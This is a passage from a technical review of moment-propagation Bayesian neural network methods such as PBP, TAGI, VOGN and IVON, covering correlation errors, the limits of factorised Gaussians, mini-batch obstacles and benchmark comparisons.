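With Gaussian weights, step 2 has a closed form. The method is exact for one Bayesian layer with fixed inputs and fixed output weights. It does not extend to a second Bayesian layer because the neurons in that layer would share the same random inputs, making the terms dependent, and the product rule fails for dependent terms. Thompson and colleagues call this the method's greatest limitation.

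The exact distribution did not reliably improve ordinary predictions. On the regression benchmark, the method only tied with a version of deterministic VI that ignores correlations. With a Bayesian layer on top of a trained image network, it had the lowest calibration error of any method on CIFAR-100, at 3.1 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent for deterministic VI. But on CIFAR-10 its error was 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for deterministic VI.

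### Neurons that share their inputs

Neurons in the second hidden layer all receive the same random signals, so their pre-activations are correlated even if all the weights are independent. Let h_j be the output of neuron j in the layer below, and m_ij the mean of the weight that carries it to neuron i. For two different neurons i and k,

Cov(a_i, a_k) = Σ_j Σ_l m_ij m_kl Cov(h_j, h_l)

Even if the signals h are independent, the terms with j = l remain, so two neurons with similar mean weights will be positively correlated.

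Even small correlations between neurons can add up to a large error in the variance. If K neurons have equal variances, equal output weights and a correlation ρ between each pair, the true variance of their weighted sum is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times the value that assumes independence. With 50 neurons and a correlation of only 0.02, the true variance is almost twice as large. Kuang and Lin give an extreme example in which m hidden neurons all copy one input of variance 1 and the output averages them. The output's variance is also 1, but a method that assumes independence gets 1/m. Assuming independence can also overstate the variance. If half of the copies have positive output weights and the other half have negative weights of the same size, the signals cancel exactly and the true variance is zero.

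Deterministic VI avoids assuming independence by carrying a full covariance matrix through the network. This is difficult at the rectifier, where the average product of two correlated rectified signals requires a two-dimensional integral. Wu and colleagues approximate the integral by the simple form it takes when the means are far from zero, plus a bell-shaped correction near the origin.

Wright and colleagues replaced this approximation with an infinite series in the correlation ρ between the two pre-activations:

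Cov(z_i, z_j) = Σ_n (ρⁿ/n!) × (σ_iⁿ ∂ⁿE[z_i]/∂μ_iⁿ) × (σ_jⁿ ∂ⁿE[z_j]/∂μ_jⁿ), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here z is the rectified signal, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its pre-activation. The first term is the covariance of the pre-activations multiplied by each neuron's probability of being active. For two N(0, 1) pre-activations with a correlation of 0.5, this term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second term adds 0.020, which brings the total close to the exact value of 0.145. Over a grid of means with the same correlation, the largest error was 0.116 for the approximation of Wu and colleagues, 0.020 for one term of the series and 0.0004 for four terms. Kuang and Lin have since found exact formulas that need no series.

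Propagating full covariances through a layer with d inputs and d outputs takes time that grows as d³ and memory that grows as d². A diagonal version, which keeps only the variances, takes time proportional to the number of weights, d², as ordinary backpropagation does. On the hardware Wu and colleagues used, the full version took about as long as 300 random samples, and the diagonal version about as long as one.

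### Do better covariances improve predictions?

Wu and colleagues were surprised that the diagonal version predicted almost as well as the full one. The largest difference in log-likelihood on their nine regression data sets was 0.07. But these networks had one hidden layer, so there were no correlations between hidden neurons for the diagonal version to ignore. The two versions could differ only in how they treated the network's two outputs, the prediction and the noise level. The result is therefore little evidence of how much the independence assumption harms predictions in deeper networks.

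The same problem affects the training experiments of Wright and colleagues, which also used one hidden layer. Their log-likelihoods were slightly higher than deterministic VI's on five of nine data sets, the same on three and lower on one. Every difference was well within the variation between data splits.

The benchmark by Thompson and colleagues is more informative because its networks for these methods had two Bayesian layers. The diagonal version had a higher log-likelihood than the full version on all eight data sets. The gap was clear on Energy (−0.99 versus −1.23) and small on most others. The series by Wright and colleagues, which computes covariances even more accurately, did worse than deterministic VI on seven data sets and tied on one, though it also used a different training procedure.

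So more accurate propagation did not lead to better predictions. A plausible reason, offered by Kuang and Lin, is that a network trained with a biased formula can adjust its weight distribution until the biased predictions fit the data. Good test scores then show that the formula and the weights work well together, not that either is accurate. Kuang and Lin therefore trained their own networks by sampling and compared the formulas only afterwards.

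A weight distribution that is already fixed leaves less room for such compensation. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) propagate only variances through large trained networks, including transformers, where they estimate that full covariances would take 10³ to 10⁵ times the memory of an ordinary forward pass. They report that errors, mainly from the independence and Gaussian assumptions, compound with depth. To correct for this, they multiply the variances at selected layers by constants fitted on held-out data.

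### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Even a perfect forward pass would be limited by a factorised weight distribution. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proved that a network with one hidden layer and such a distribution cannot have low predictive uncertainty at two separated groups of inputs and much higher uncertainty between them.

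Their theorem covers any fully connected network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and any factorised Gaussian over its weights. Let V(x) be the variance of the network's output at input x. For a point r on the straight line between p and q,

V(r) ≤ V(p) + V(q)

This holds in two cases:

- The line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are.
- The line runs parallel to one input axis and crosses zero on that axis, and r is closer to zero on it than p and q are.

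If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most 0.14 at r, no matter how wide the gap is.

The reason becomes visible when the variance is split up. Let m_k and s_k be the mean and variance of the output weight of hidden neuron k, z_k the neuron's output, and s_b the variance of the output offset. Then

V(x) = Σ s_k E[z_k(x)²] + s_b + Σ m_k² Var[z_k(x)]

For any fixed incoming weights, z_k(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves is convex, so it cannot form a hump between two low points. The terms with Var[z_k(x)] are not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that they obey a similar restriction. Correlated output weights would add cross terms, some of them negative, which could keep the variance low at the data while letting it rise in between.

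The theorem applies to PBP because it covers every distribution in the family, however an algorithm chooses one, and Foong and colleagues list PBP among the methods that use this family. PBP divides the weighted sums by √K, but this only rescales the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, PBP also computes V(x) exactly, so its reported variances satisfy the bound too. A better optimiser, prior or treatment of repeated examples could not remove the limit. The theorem does not cover the original EBP because its neurons are threshold units.

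This may help explain why PBP left almost no uncertainty about the weights in the data gap that Yao and colleagues tested, although double counting could also have contributed.

Exact inference does not have this limitation. Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden neurons on two clusters of points in the plane. HMC and a Gaussian process both became much less certain between the clusters, while a factorised Gaussian fitted by VI was as confident there as at the data.

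They then tested active learning on the Naval data set, whose inputs vary mostly along one direction, so that many points lie between others. Each method started with five examples and added 50 more, either at random or by picking the input with the largest predictive variance. The targets have unit variance, so always predicting the average gives an error near 1.

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, random | Gaussian process, chosen | Factorised VI, random | Factorised VI, chosen |
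|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by their variance worked very badly for the factorised Gaussian. It kept picking points at the edges of the data and ignored whole clusters near the centre. Naval was also the only data set on which choosing examples had not helped PBP, although the loss there was tiny.

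The bound covers only certain lines, and which ones depends on where the origin is, although researchers usually centre their inputs, which puts the origin among the data. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows, because the bound for a point inside a box is the sum of the variances at all the corners, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners.

The theorem does not hold for deeper networks either. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, a factorised Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely. Their construction uses two neurons in the second hidden layer. One carries the desired mean through a nearly certain output weight. The other carries the square root of the desired variance through an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, which adds the desired variance without changing the mean.

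Training did not find such solutions. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, VI's standard deviation between the clusters was often too small by a factor of ten. Even when Foong and colleagues started from a weight distribution with the right uncertainty, further training removed it. They suspect that the VI objective is part of the cause. PBP has a different objective, so these experiments do not show how a deep PBP network would behave. The experiments were also small, and Foong and colleagues acknowledge an opposing argument, based partly on large image-classification benchmarks, that factorised Gaussians become less restrictive with depth.

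### Blurring the permuted copies

Exact moment matching would also average over equivalent copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons. For example, a network with one input, two hidden rectified linear units and no offsets computes f(x) = x if its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, −1). Swapping the two neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1) but leaves the function the same.

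Suppose the posterior puts half of its probability on each of these two settings. Then f(x) = x with probability 1. But each weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1, and exact moment matching with a factorised Gaussian gives N(0, 1) for all four weights. The predicted output then has mean 0 and standard deviation |x|, so at x = 3 the network predicts 0 ± 3 when the exact answer is 3.

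Keeping the correlations helps only partly. The Gaussian with the full covariance matrix predicts the correct mean, x, but its predictive standard deviation is 1.41|x| when it should be zero, because the posterior has no uncertainty about the function.

Rectified linear units have another symmetry that ordering the neurons does not remove. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged. The prior density differs between these settings, but the likelihood is the same for all of them, so the posterior has a long curved ridge. A Gaussian cannot match the curve, and a factorised Gaussian also cannot represent the correlations between the weights.

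PBP initialises its means at random, which favours one copy and so avoids the worst of the blurring. A more accurate method should therefore aim to match the mean and variance around a single copy rather than those of the whole posterior.

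## Why did mainstream deep learning not adopt these methods?

Inaccuracy alone does not explain why EBP and PBP stayed on small networks. Monte Carlo dropout is also a crude approximation to the posterior, yet *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop et al., 2019) described its use as common.

Practical obstacles are more likely explanations. We call an obstacle demonstrated if mathematics or measurements establish it, plausible if it fits the facts but nobody has isolated its effect, and historical if later work removed it. Even a demonstrated obstacle may not be why people chose other methods.

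### More than two classes

Most image classifiers have more than two classes and use the softmax function, which leaves PBP's Z with no closed form. For a network with one output z_j per class, the softmax is

p(y | z) = e^{z_y} / Σ_j e^{z_j}

PBP's forward pass gives each output a Gaussian distribution N(ν_j, λ_j), and Z is the average of this fraction over those Gaussians.

The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues tried rests on two facts. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithm, and the average of e^z under a Gaussian is exp(ν + λ/2). Applying these facts in turn gives

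log Z ≥ ν_y − E[ log Σ_j e^{z_j} ] ≥ ν_y − log Σ_j exp(ν_j + λ_j/2)

Let t_j be the softmax of the values ν_j + λ_j/2. The derivative of the last expression with respect to ν_j is 1 − t_j for the correct class and −t_j for the others, and the derivative with respect to λ_j is −t_j/2.

A small example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose there are two classes and each output is only an adjustable offset with the belief N(0, 1). By symmetry Z is 0.5, but the bound gives 0.30. The exact ADF update moves the correct class's offset to a mean of 0.36 and a variance of 0.87. Using the bound's derivatives instead gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so a single label removes three quarters of the variance. If the variance had started at 2, the same update would have made it −1. In a full network the change is spread over many weights, so each is affected less.

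The alternative was to sample the outputs. The forward pass stays analytic up to the last layer, and the algorithm then draws S sets of outputs, z_j = ν_j + √λ_j ε_j, with each ε_j from a standard Gaussian. The gradient is approximately

∇log Z ≈ (1/Z) × (1/S) Σ ∇p(y | z), summed over the S draws

Because the randomness is in ε, the chain rule gives the derivatives with respect to ν and λ. Z must also be estimated, for instance from the same draws. With one draw, the expression then reduces to the gradient of log p(y | z), whose average is the gradient of the first, tighter bound above. This may be why sampling beat the looser bound even with S = 1.

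Ghosh and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits (MNIST), six kinds of human activity and 11 conditions of an electric drive. They used two hidden layers of 400 neurons and 100 passes, and sampling was clearly better. On artificial data with 10 and 100 classes, results with one draw varied a lot between runs, but results with 10 draws were nearly as stable as with 100. On MNIST, both EBP and PBP made fewer errors than the earlier EBP networks of Cheng and colleagues, and about as many as the variational method Bayes by Backprop had made with the same architecture.

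Counts were easier to handle. If a count has a Poisson distribution with rate e^z, and z is N(ν, λ) with a small λ, the rate approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape 1/λ and scale λe^ν. Averaging the Poisson over this gamma gives a negative binomial distribution, so Z has a closed form. This distribution has mean μ = e^ν and variance μ + λμ². With μ = 100 and λ = 0.04, the variance is 500, compared with 100 if the rate were certain. On hourly bicycle hire data, PBP with this output had a log-likelihood of −3.21, compared with −5.12 for ordinary PBP with its predictions rounded to whole numbers.

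The restriction on outputs affected some users. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (2017) used ADF only with the function Φ, as in the one-weight classifier, and developed a separate method for other output functions because of ADF's computational limits. But a workable softmax for neural networks existed within a year of PBP, so the restriction is no longer an obstacle for them.

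### A new rule for every layer

A method that samples weights works with any network that ordinary software can train. It draws a set of weights, runs the usual forward pass and computes the gradients by automatic differentiation. Moment propagation instead needs a formula for how each type of layer changes the mean and variance of its inputs.

Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, give a general recipe for networks with fixed weights and uncertain inputs. They treat the layers as the successive factors in ADF and project each layer's output back to independent Gaussians. How hard this is depends on the layer:

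- **Convolution** is a weighted sum, so PBP's formulas for the pre-activation still apply. But the same uncertain weights act at every position in the image, which makes the outputs correlated, and the formulas ignore this.
- **Max pooling** keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. The maximum of two independent Gaussians is not Gaussian, but its mean has a closed form, m₁Φ(α) + m₂Φ(−α) + θφ(α), where θ² = v₁ + v₂ and α = (m₁ − m₂)/θ. For two N(0, 1) values it is 0.56. Larger groups need repeated approximation.
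- **Batch normalisation** rescales each signal by its mean and spread over a mini-batch. After training these are constants and the rule is trivial. During training they depend on the whole mini-batch, while PBP processes one example at a time.
- **Layer normalisation** divides by the spread of the current example's own signals, so it needs the moments of a ratio of dependent quantities.
- **Attention**, the central operation in transformers, multiplies uncertain signals together, applies a softmax and uses the results to weight other uncertain signals.

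These difficulties still limit software. Sommerfeld and colleagues expected residual connections to be simple, because they only add signals. Normalisation would need a new approximation for division, and transformers would also need one for the exponential function. Wieczorek and colleagues showed that variance can be propagated through transformers, but they applied this to networks that other methods had already trained.

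Having the formulas may not be enough to train a large network. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) used VI to train networks with factorised Gaussian weights, either by sampling the weights or by propagating moments. They also transferred the weight distributions from the sampled networks to the moment-propagating version, rescaled the variances and trained a little further. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The digits dataset is MNIST plus deliberately ambiguous images, and CINIC-10 is a harder dataset related to CIFAR-10.

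| Network and data | Sampling | Moment propagation only | Transferred, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 96.3 | 97.7 | 97.1 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| ResNet-18, digits | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 81.5 | 32.3 | 63.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the network could represent a good solution with moment propagation, but training with moment propagation did not find one. On CINIC-10, even the transferred solution lost much of its accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because the sampled networks started from ordinarily trained weights on both datasets, and Klein and colleagues searched at length for good settings. They also used a variational objective rather than PBP's updates.

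Deriving and programming new rules is therefore a demonstrated burden. It is only plausible that PBP would also have failed to train such networks well.

### One example at a time

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same weights to many examples at once. Hernández-Lobato and Adams designed PBP to update its distribution over every weight after each example, and each update starts from the result of the last, so processing examples one at a time would leave most of the processor idle.

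Computing the ADF updates for a whole mini-batch from the same starting belief and adding them up gives wrong results, even for a single weight. Suppose the belief is N(0, 1), the noise variance is 1, and ten examples all have input 1 and target 1. Each update raises the mean by 0.5 and lowers the variance by 0.5. Adding all ten gives a mean of 5 and a variance of −4, but the correct values are 0.91 and 0.09. Averaging them gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, as if there had been only one example.

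Ordinary gradients do add up. At fixed weights, the log-likelihood of a mini-batch is a sum over its examples, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. ADF's Z is an average over uncertain weights, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

E[ t₁(w) t₂(w) ] ≠ E[ t₁(w) ] × E[ t₂(w) ]

The two sides differ because the examples share their weights. Learning from one example changes how probable the next one is.

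Adding the sites' precisions, as in EP, works better. In the example above, each site has precision 1 and mean 1, so ten sites and the prior give the exact answer. But this method also fails when the weights have a factorised distribution and several of them contribute to the same output. With ten N(0, 1) weights, all with input 1, and 100 examples with target 1, adding the 100 sites gives a predicted output of 9.1, when the correct prediction is almost exactly 1. The prediction is too high because every site corrects the full initial error, whereas sequential updates would each correct only the error that remained.

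Damping can prevent the overshoot, but it slows learning and adds a setting to tune. Another option is to compute Z jointly for the whole mini-batch, which requires the covariance between the outputs for every pair of examples. With 128 examples and one output, the method must propagate 8,256 variances and covariances through the network's layers.

So PBP's updates do not carry over directly to mini-batches. It is less clear how much this slows training. The message-passing method of Sommerfeld and colleagues also works through each mini-batch in sequence, and it trains up to 100 times more slowly than AdamW. But they attribute the slowness partly to less optimised software and to 8-byte numbers, which graphics processors handle less efficiently. Message passing can also be done in parallel, since Lucibello and colleagues processed mini-batches together.

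Competitors that used mini-batches soon appeared. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) introduced a method that updates a set of networks by gradients while pushing them apart, so that together they cover the posterior. With mini-batches of 100 examples, or 1,000 on the largest data set, it was faster and more accurate than PBP on nearly all of the data sets in PBP's benchmark.

### Two numbers per weight

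Storing a variance for every weight doubles the size of the network. Adam, the standard optimiser, already keeps two running averages for every weight during training, so memory for the weights is an unlikely reason for rejecting PBP. The doubling matters more after training if the network runs on a small device.

Propagating moments makes the forward pass slower. Klein and colleagues wrote and tuned moment-propagating layers for the processors in phones and small computers. On average, prediction took 3.4 times as long as in the ordinary version of the same network for a fully connected network, 9.2 times as long for LeNet-5 and 15.7 times as long for ResNet-18. In LeNet-5, rectifiers and pooling, which normally take almost no time, took over half of the running time even after tuning.

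Sampling is slow too, because it needs many forward passes per prediction. Klein and colleagues found their moment-propagating method 26 times faster than drawing 30 samples on ResNet-18, and 1,648 times faster on the fully connected network. These figures overstate the advantage, because the sampled version ran in general research software that they had not tuned in the same way. Based on their times for the tuned ordinary ResNet-18, 30 passes would take only about 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as one moment-propagating pass, ignoring the time to draw the weights.

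Making only the last layer of ResNet-18 Bayesian cut prediction time from 1,025 milliseconds to 36, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.0 per cent. On CINIC-10, however, accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

The demonstrated overhead of these methods cannot alone explain why mainstream deep learning did not adopt them, since people accept similar overhead from other methods. For example, an ensemble of five networks takes five times as long to train as one network.

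### Rivals that kept the training code

*Bayes by Backprop*, published in the same year as PBP, also learns a factorised Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. It samples each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian, then runs an ordinary forward and backward pass. The gradient for μ is the usual gradient for w, and the gradient for σ is that gradient times ε. The loss also includes a term for the KL divergence from the prior. Users could keep their layers, mini-batches and optimiser, but had to replace each weight with two parameters. The random draws make the gradients noisy, and Osawa and colleagues found training very slow. With LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 64.6 per cent accuracy after 800 passes through the training data, compared with 67.7 per cent for Adam after 210. They could not train larger networks with it.

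*Monte Carlo dropout* treats each random pattern of removed neurons as a draw from an approximate posterior, so the spread of the predictions measures the uncertainty. Anyone whose network already used dropout could keep the training program and even the trained weights. In ImageNet tests by Osawa and colleagues, a training pass took only 4 per cent longer with dropout than without it. The quality of the uncertainty estimates depended heavily on the dropout rate, which the user has to choose.

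Deep ensembles don't require changing the network either, because the user just runs the existing training program several times. The trained networks tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer. An ensemble needs several times as much computation for training and prediction, and several times as much storage, as a single network.

The *Laplace approximation* starts from a good setting w* of the weights, found by ordinary training. Near w*, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly an upside-down parabola, like the logarithm of a Gaussian, so the method approximates the posterior by N(w*, H⁻¹), where the matrix H measures how sharply the negative log-posterior curves at w*. H is far too large to use in full for a big network, so people often simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. The method requires no changes to the training code and can add uncertainty estimates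 to a network that somebody else trained.

PBP required users to change much more. They had to replace the forward pass, loss, optimiser and mini-batches together, and in return they no longer had to tune a learning rate. This difference plausibly mattered a great deal, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### A factorised Gaussian on ImageNet and GPT-2

Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN), the method that Osawa and colleagues scaled up, makes VI look like Adam. It keeps a mean μ and a curvature estimate s for every weight. For each mini-batch, it draws weights w from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient g_i of each example's loss and updates

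s ← (1 − β) s + β × average of g_i²

μ ← μ − α (average of g_i + δμ/N) / (s + δ/N)

variance = 1/(Ns + δ)

Here α and β are step sizes, N is the number of training examples and δ is the prior precision. As in ADF, the step for the mean is proportional to the weight's variance. But the precision does not grow with every pass, because s is a running average that the formula multiplies by N once. VOGN can therefore go through the data many times without double counting. (With randomly cropped and flipped images, Osawa and colleagues did multiply N by 5 or 10, which improved the results.)

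Adam averages the gradients in a mini-batch and then squares the result, whereas VOGN squares each example's gradient and then averages the squares. For two examples with gradients 1 and −1, Adam's result is 0 and VOGN's is 1. Because VOGN needs a separate gradient for each example, it was two to five times slower than Adam in most tests.

Osawa and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with VOGN, Adam and plain gradient descent, using 128 GPUs. VOGN was 67.4 per cent accurate, compared with 66.4 for Adam and 67.8 for gradient descent. Its calibration error was 0.029, less than half that of either other method. Each pass through the training data took 76 seconds with VOGN, compared with 44 for the others.

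Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) removes the need for separate gradients. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, estimate the curvature from the mini-batch's average gradient g at the sampled weights:

ĥ = g (w − μ)/σ²

A loss of ½hw², which has curvature h, shows why this works. Its gradient at w = μ + σε is h(μ + σε), so ĥ = h(με/σ + ε²), which averages to h.

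A single estimate can be negative, and a running average of such estimates could lead to a negative variance, a fault familiar from EP and PBP. IVON adds a correction to the average. Write a for the current curvature plus the weight-decay setting (which acts as the prior), and u for the change that the running average would make. The new value is

a + u + u²/(2a) = [ a² + (a + u)² ] / (2a)

This is positive whatever u is, so IVON never has to skip an update as PBP does.

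Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. The 773-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.6 on unseen text when trained with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was 77.5 per cent accurate with IVON, 76.6 with gradient descent and 75.2 with AdamW. Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computing requirements as nearly identical to Adam's. That holds for a small image network, but in their own measurements the 125- and 355-million-parameter language models took 23 and 19 per cent longer to train with IVON.

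They also compared the main rivals on CIFAR-10, using a network small enough for Bayes by Backprop:

| Method | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | −0.589 | 0.074 |
| Gradient descent | 91.9% | −0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | −0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, last layer | 91.5% | −0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | −0.242 | 0.008 |
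| VOGN | 92.4% | −0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | −0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five | 93.6% | −0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON networks | 94.4% | −0.179 | 0.029 |

VOGN and IVON use a factorised Gaussian approximation, as PBP does, so the approximation itself was not the barrier to scale. They fit it by sampling weights instead of propagating moments, which lets them use ordinary layers and mini-batches. They also minimise the reverse KL divergence, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

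Good predictions also don't show that the fitted Gaussian is close to the true posterior. An early version of IVON won a 2021 competition that judged methods by how well their predictions matched those of a computationally intensive reference posterior, but the winning entry combined several IVON networks rather than using a single Gaussian.

Unlike PBP, IVON needs tuning. In one test, starting its curvature estimate at 0.001 instead of 0.5 cut accuracy from 92.7 per cent to 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation.

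### Which methods do people use at scale?

Bayesian methods in general, not only those based on ADF, have remained uncommon. Osawa and colleagues wrote in 2019 that practitioners rarely used them, mainly because of the computation required. In 2025, Klein and colleagues described deep ensembles as widely used because they are simple and effective. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, from the same year, calls ensemble-based methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, a more practical way to estimate uncertainty. All three sources give researchers' judgements rather than counts of deployed systems.

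Ordinary variational training is still hard to scale. Klein and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to be practical on ImageNet, years after VOGN had managed it with 128 processors. IVON needs much less computation and has worked on a model with 773 million parameters, but that result doesn't show that it is widely used.

Methods without PBP's specific obstacles did not become standard either, so those obstacles cannot be the whole explanation. Another plausible reason is that a posterior over the weights often adds little to what users can get from simpler methods. On ImageNet, averaging 64 draws from IVON's posterior raised accuracy only from 77.3 to 77.5 per cent, although it also cut the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.022. Someone who needs better uncertainty estimates and has the compute for several training runs can use an ensemble, which had a better log-likelihood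 on CIFAR-10 than any single Bayesian network in the comparison.

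## Which later methods descend from them?

Few later methods adopt EBP or PBP in full. More often they share one component with them, such as the moment formulas, the Gaussian weight updates or EP's sites. Several of these components are older than both algorithms, so a method that cites PBP may have taken the component from earlier work.

### Fast dropout came first

Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, carried Gaussians through multilayer networks a year before EBP and two years before PBP. They wanted to speed up dropout, which is slow because training has to try many random patterns of removed neurons. Suppose each input xᵢ to a neuron survives with probability p. The weighted sum of the survivors has

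mean = p Σ wᵢxᵢ

variance = p(1 − p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

With many inputs, this sum is roughly Gaussian. The algorithm can then average over this Gaussian, or draw one number from it, instead of deciding separately whether to remove each input. Wang and Manning report a speedup of about ten times and more stable training. Duvenaud's (2013) summary of the paper, *ICML Highlight*, adds that the speedup holds under certain conditions.

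Fast dropout's variance formula is PBP's formula for known inputs, with p(1 − p)wᵢ² in place of the weight's learned variance. Fast dropout therefore has much of PBP's forward pass but no posterior. A weight's size and the dropout rate determine its variance, regardless of how much data the network has seen. Wieczorek and colleagues trace closed-form propagation back further, to rules that Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1999.

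*Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work. It adds learned noise to a generative model that turns random numbers into an image or a crystal structure in many small steps. The method carries the variance through the network at every step, which gives each sample a confidence score with about as much computation as generating it once. The paper credits Wang and Manning, along with later work on dropout, for the propagation.

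### Tractable approximate Gaussian inference

Tractable approximate Gaussian inference (TAGI) is the closest relative of PBP as a training algorithm. Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri presented it in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). They cite PBP and compare their results with it, but they build on Kalman filtering. Their backward pass is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, a 1965 method that uses later measurements to revise earlier estimates of a changing state.

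TAGI's forward pass treats the product of a weight and a signal as Gaussian, with the same mean and variance as in PBP. It handles the nonlinear function more crudely than PBP does, because it linearises the function at the mean, like the extended Kalman filter.

The backward pass contains no loss function. It first updates the belief about the output from the target, then the belief about each earlier layer from the one after it. Let w be a weight with mean m_w and variance v_w, and let m_a be the mean of the signal it multiplies. The pre-activation it feeds had mean m_z and variance v_z before the target arrived, and m′_z and v′_z afterwards. Then

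J = v_w m_a / v_z

new m_w = m_w + J (m′_z − m_z)

new v_w = v_w + J² (v′_z − v_z)

J is the slope for predicting the weight from the pre-activation, so the weight moves by J times the change in the pre-activation.

In the output layer, where S is again the output variance plus the noise variance, these rules reduce to

new m_w = m_w + v_w m_a (y − m_z)/S

new v_w = v_w − v_w² m_a²/S

TAGI's change in the mean is the first term of PBP's update. TAGI omits the second term, which accounts for how a larger weight amplifies the uncertainty in its signal. If the signal is known exactly, that term is zero and both of TAGI's updates are identical to PBP's. So the two methods are closer mathematically than their origins suggest.

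The variance update does not use the target, so a single example can never make an output weight's variance negative. This removes one of PBP's faults, but it also means that a surprising target can't make the weight more uncertain.

### Are wide layers really independent?

TAGI ignores correlations between weights and between neurons. Goulet and colleagues defend this with the example of independent N(0, 1) variables whose exact sum is observed. The observation makes the variables correlated, but the correlations are almost zero when there are more than 100 variables.

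But many small correlations add up. With 100 variables, each pair has a correlation of about −0.01 and each variable has a variance of 0.99. The sum is known exactly, so its variance is zero, but dropping the correlations raises that variance to 99, almost as if nothing had been observed.

This may partly explain why TAGI needs many passes through the data. Each pass uses the last posterior as the new prior, which counts the same data again and narrows a posterior that the independence assumption left too wide. Goulet and colleagues stop when the likelihood of held-out data peaks. On the cubic curve from the PBP experiments, with 20 training points, that took 31 passes.

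Unlike HMC's intervals, TAGI's did not widen outside the training data. Goulet and colleagues attribute this to the single-peaked posterior, but counting each data point 31 times could also have contributed.

Goulet and colleagues then ran TAGI for 40 passes on nine of the data sets from PBP's benchmark. Its errors were close to PBP's published ones, except on Energy, where TAGI did better (1.46 compared with 1.80). Its log-likelihood was higher on four data sets, lower on four and equal on one. The largest gap was on Naval, where TAGI scored 2.10 and PBP 3.73. TAGI ran more than four times as fast as PBP, though Goulet and colleagues tuned its noise level by cross-validation, whereas PBP learns it.

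### TAGI on deep networks

TAGI was extended much further than PBP for image classification. To avoid the softmax, it represents each class as a short series of yes-or-no decisions, so with ten classes, each label updates only four outputs. *Analytically Tractable Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Goulet, 2021) added rules for convolution, average pooling and normalisation. The normalisation rule computes one mean and one spread from the distributions of all the signals, then treats both as constants.

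On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with TAGI for 50 passes had an error rate of 0.64 per cent, compared with a published 0.67 per cent for the same architecture after 1,000 passes of backpropagation. The next table gives results for TAGI and other methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures for the other methods come from earlier work by Osawa and colleagues.

| Method | Error | Log-likelihood | Calibration error | Passes |
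|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGI | 13.8% | −0.588 | 0.143 | 50 |
| TAGI, half as many filters | 14.9% | −0.541 | 0.046 | 50 |
| Backpropagation | 14.0% | −0.55 | 0.082 | 160 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.2% | −0.51 | 0.166 | 161 |
| VOGN | 15.7% | −0.477 | 0.04 | 161 |

Closed-form Gaussian updates can therefore train an 18-layer network, which nobody had shown for PBP. However, all these error rates are high for the architecture. The ResNet-18 that Klein and colleagues later trained by sampling had an error rate of 8.5 per cent. TAGI needed fewer passes than backpropagation but, as Nguyen and Goulet acknowledge, used its computing time less efficiently.

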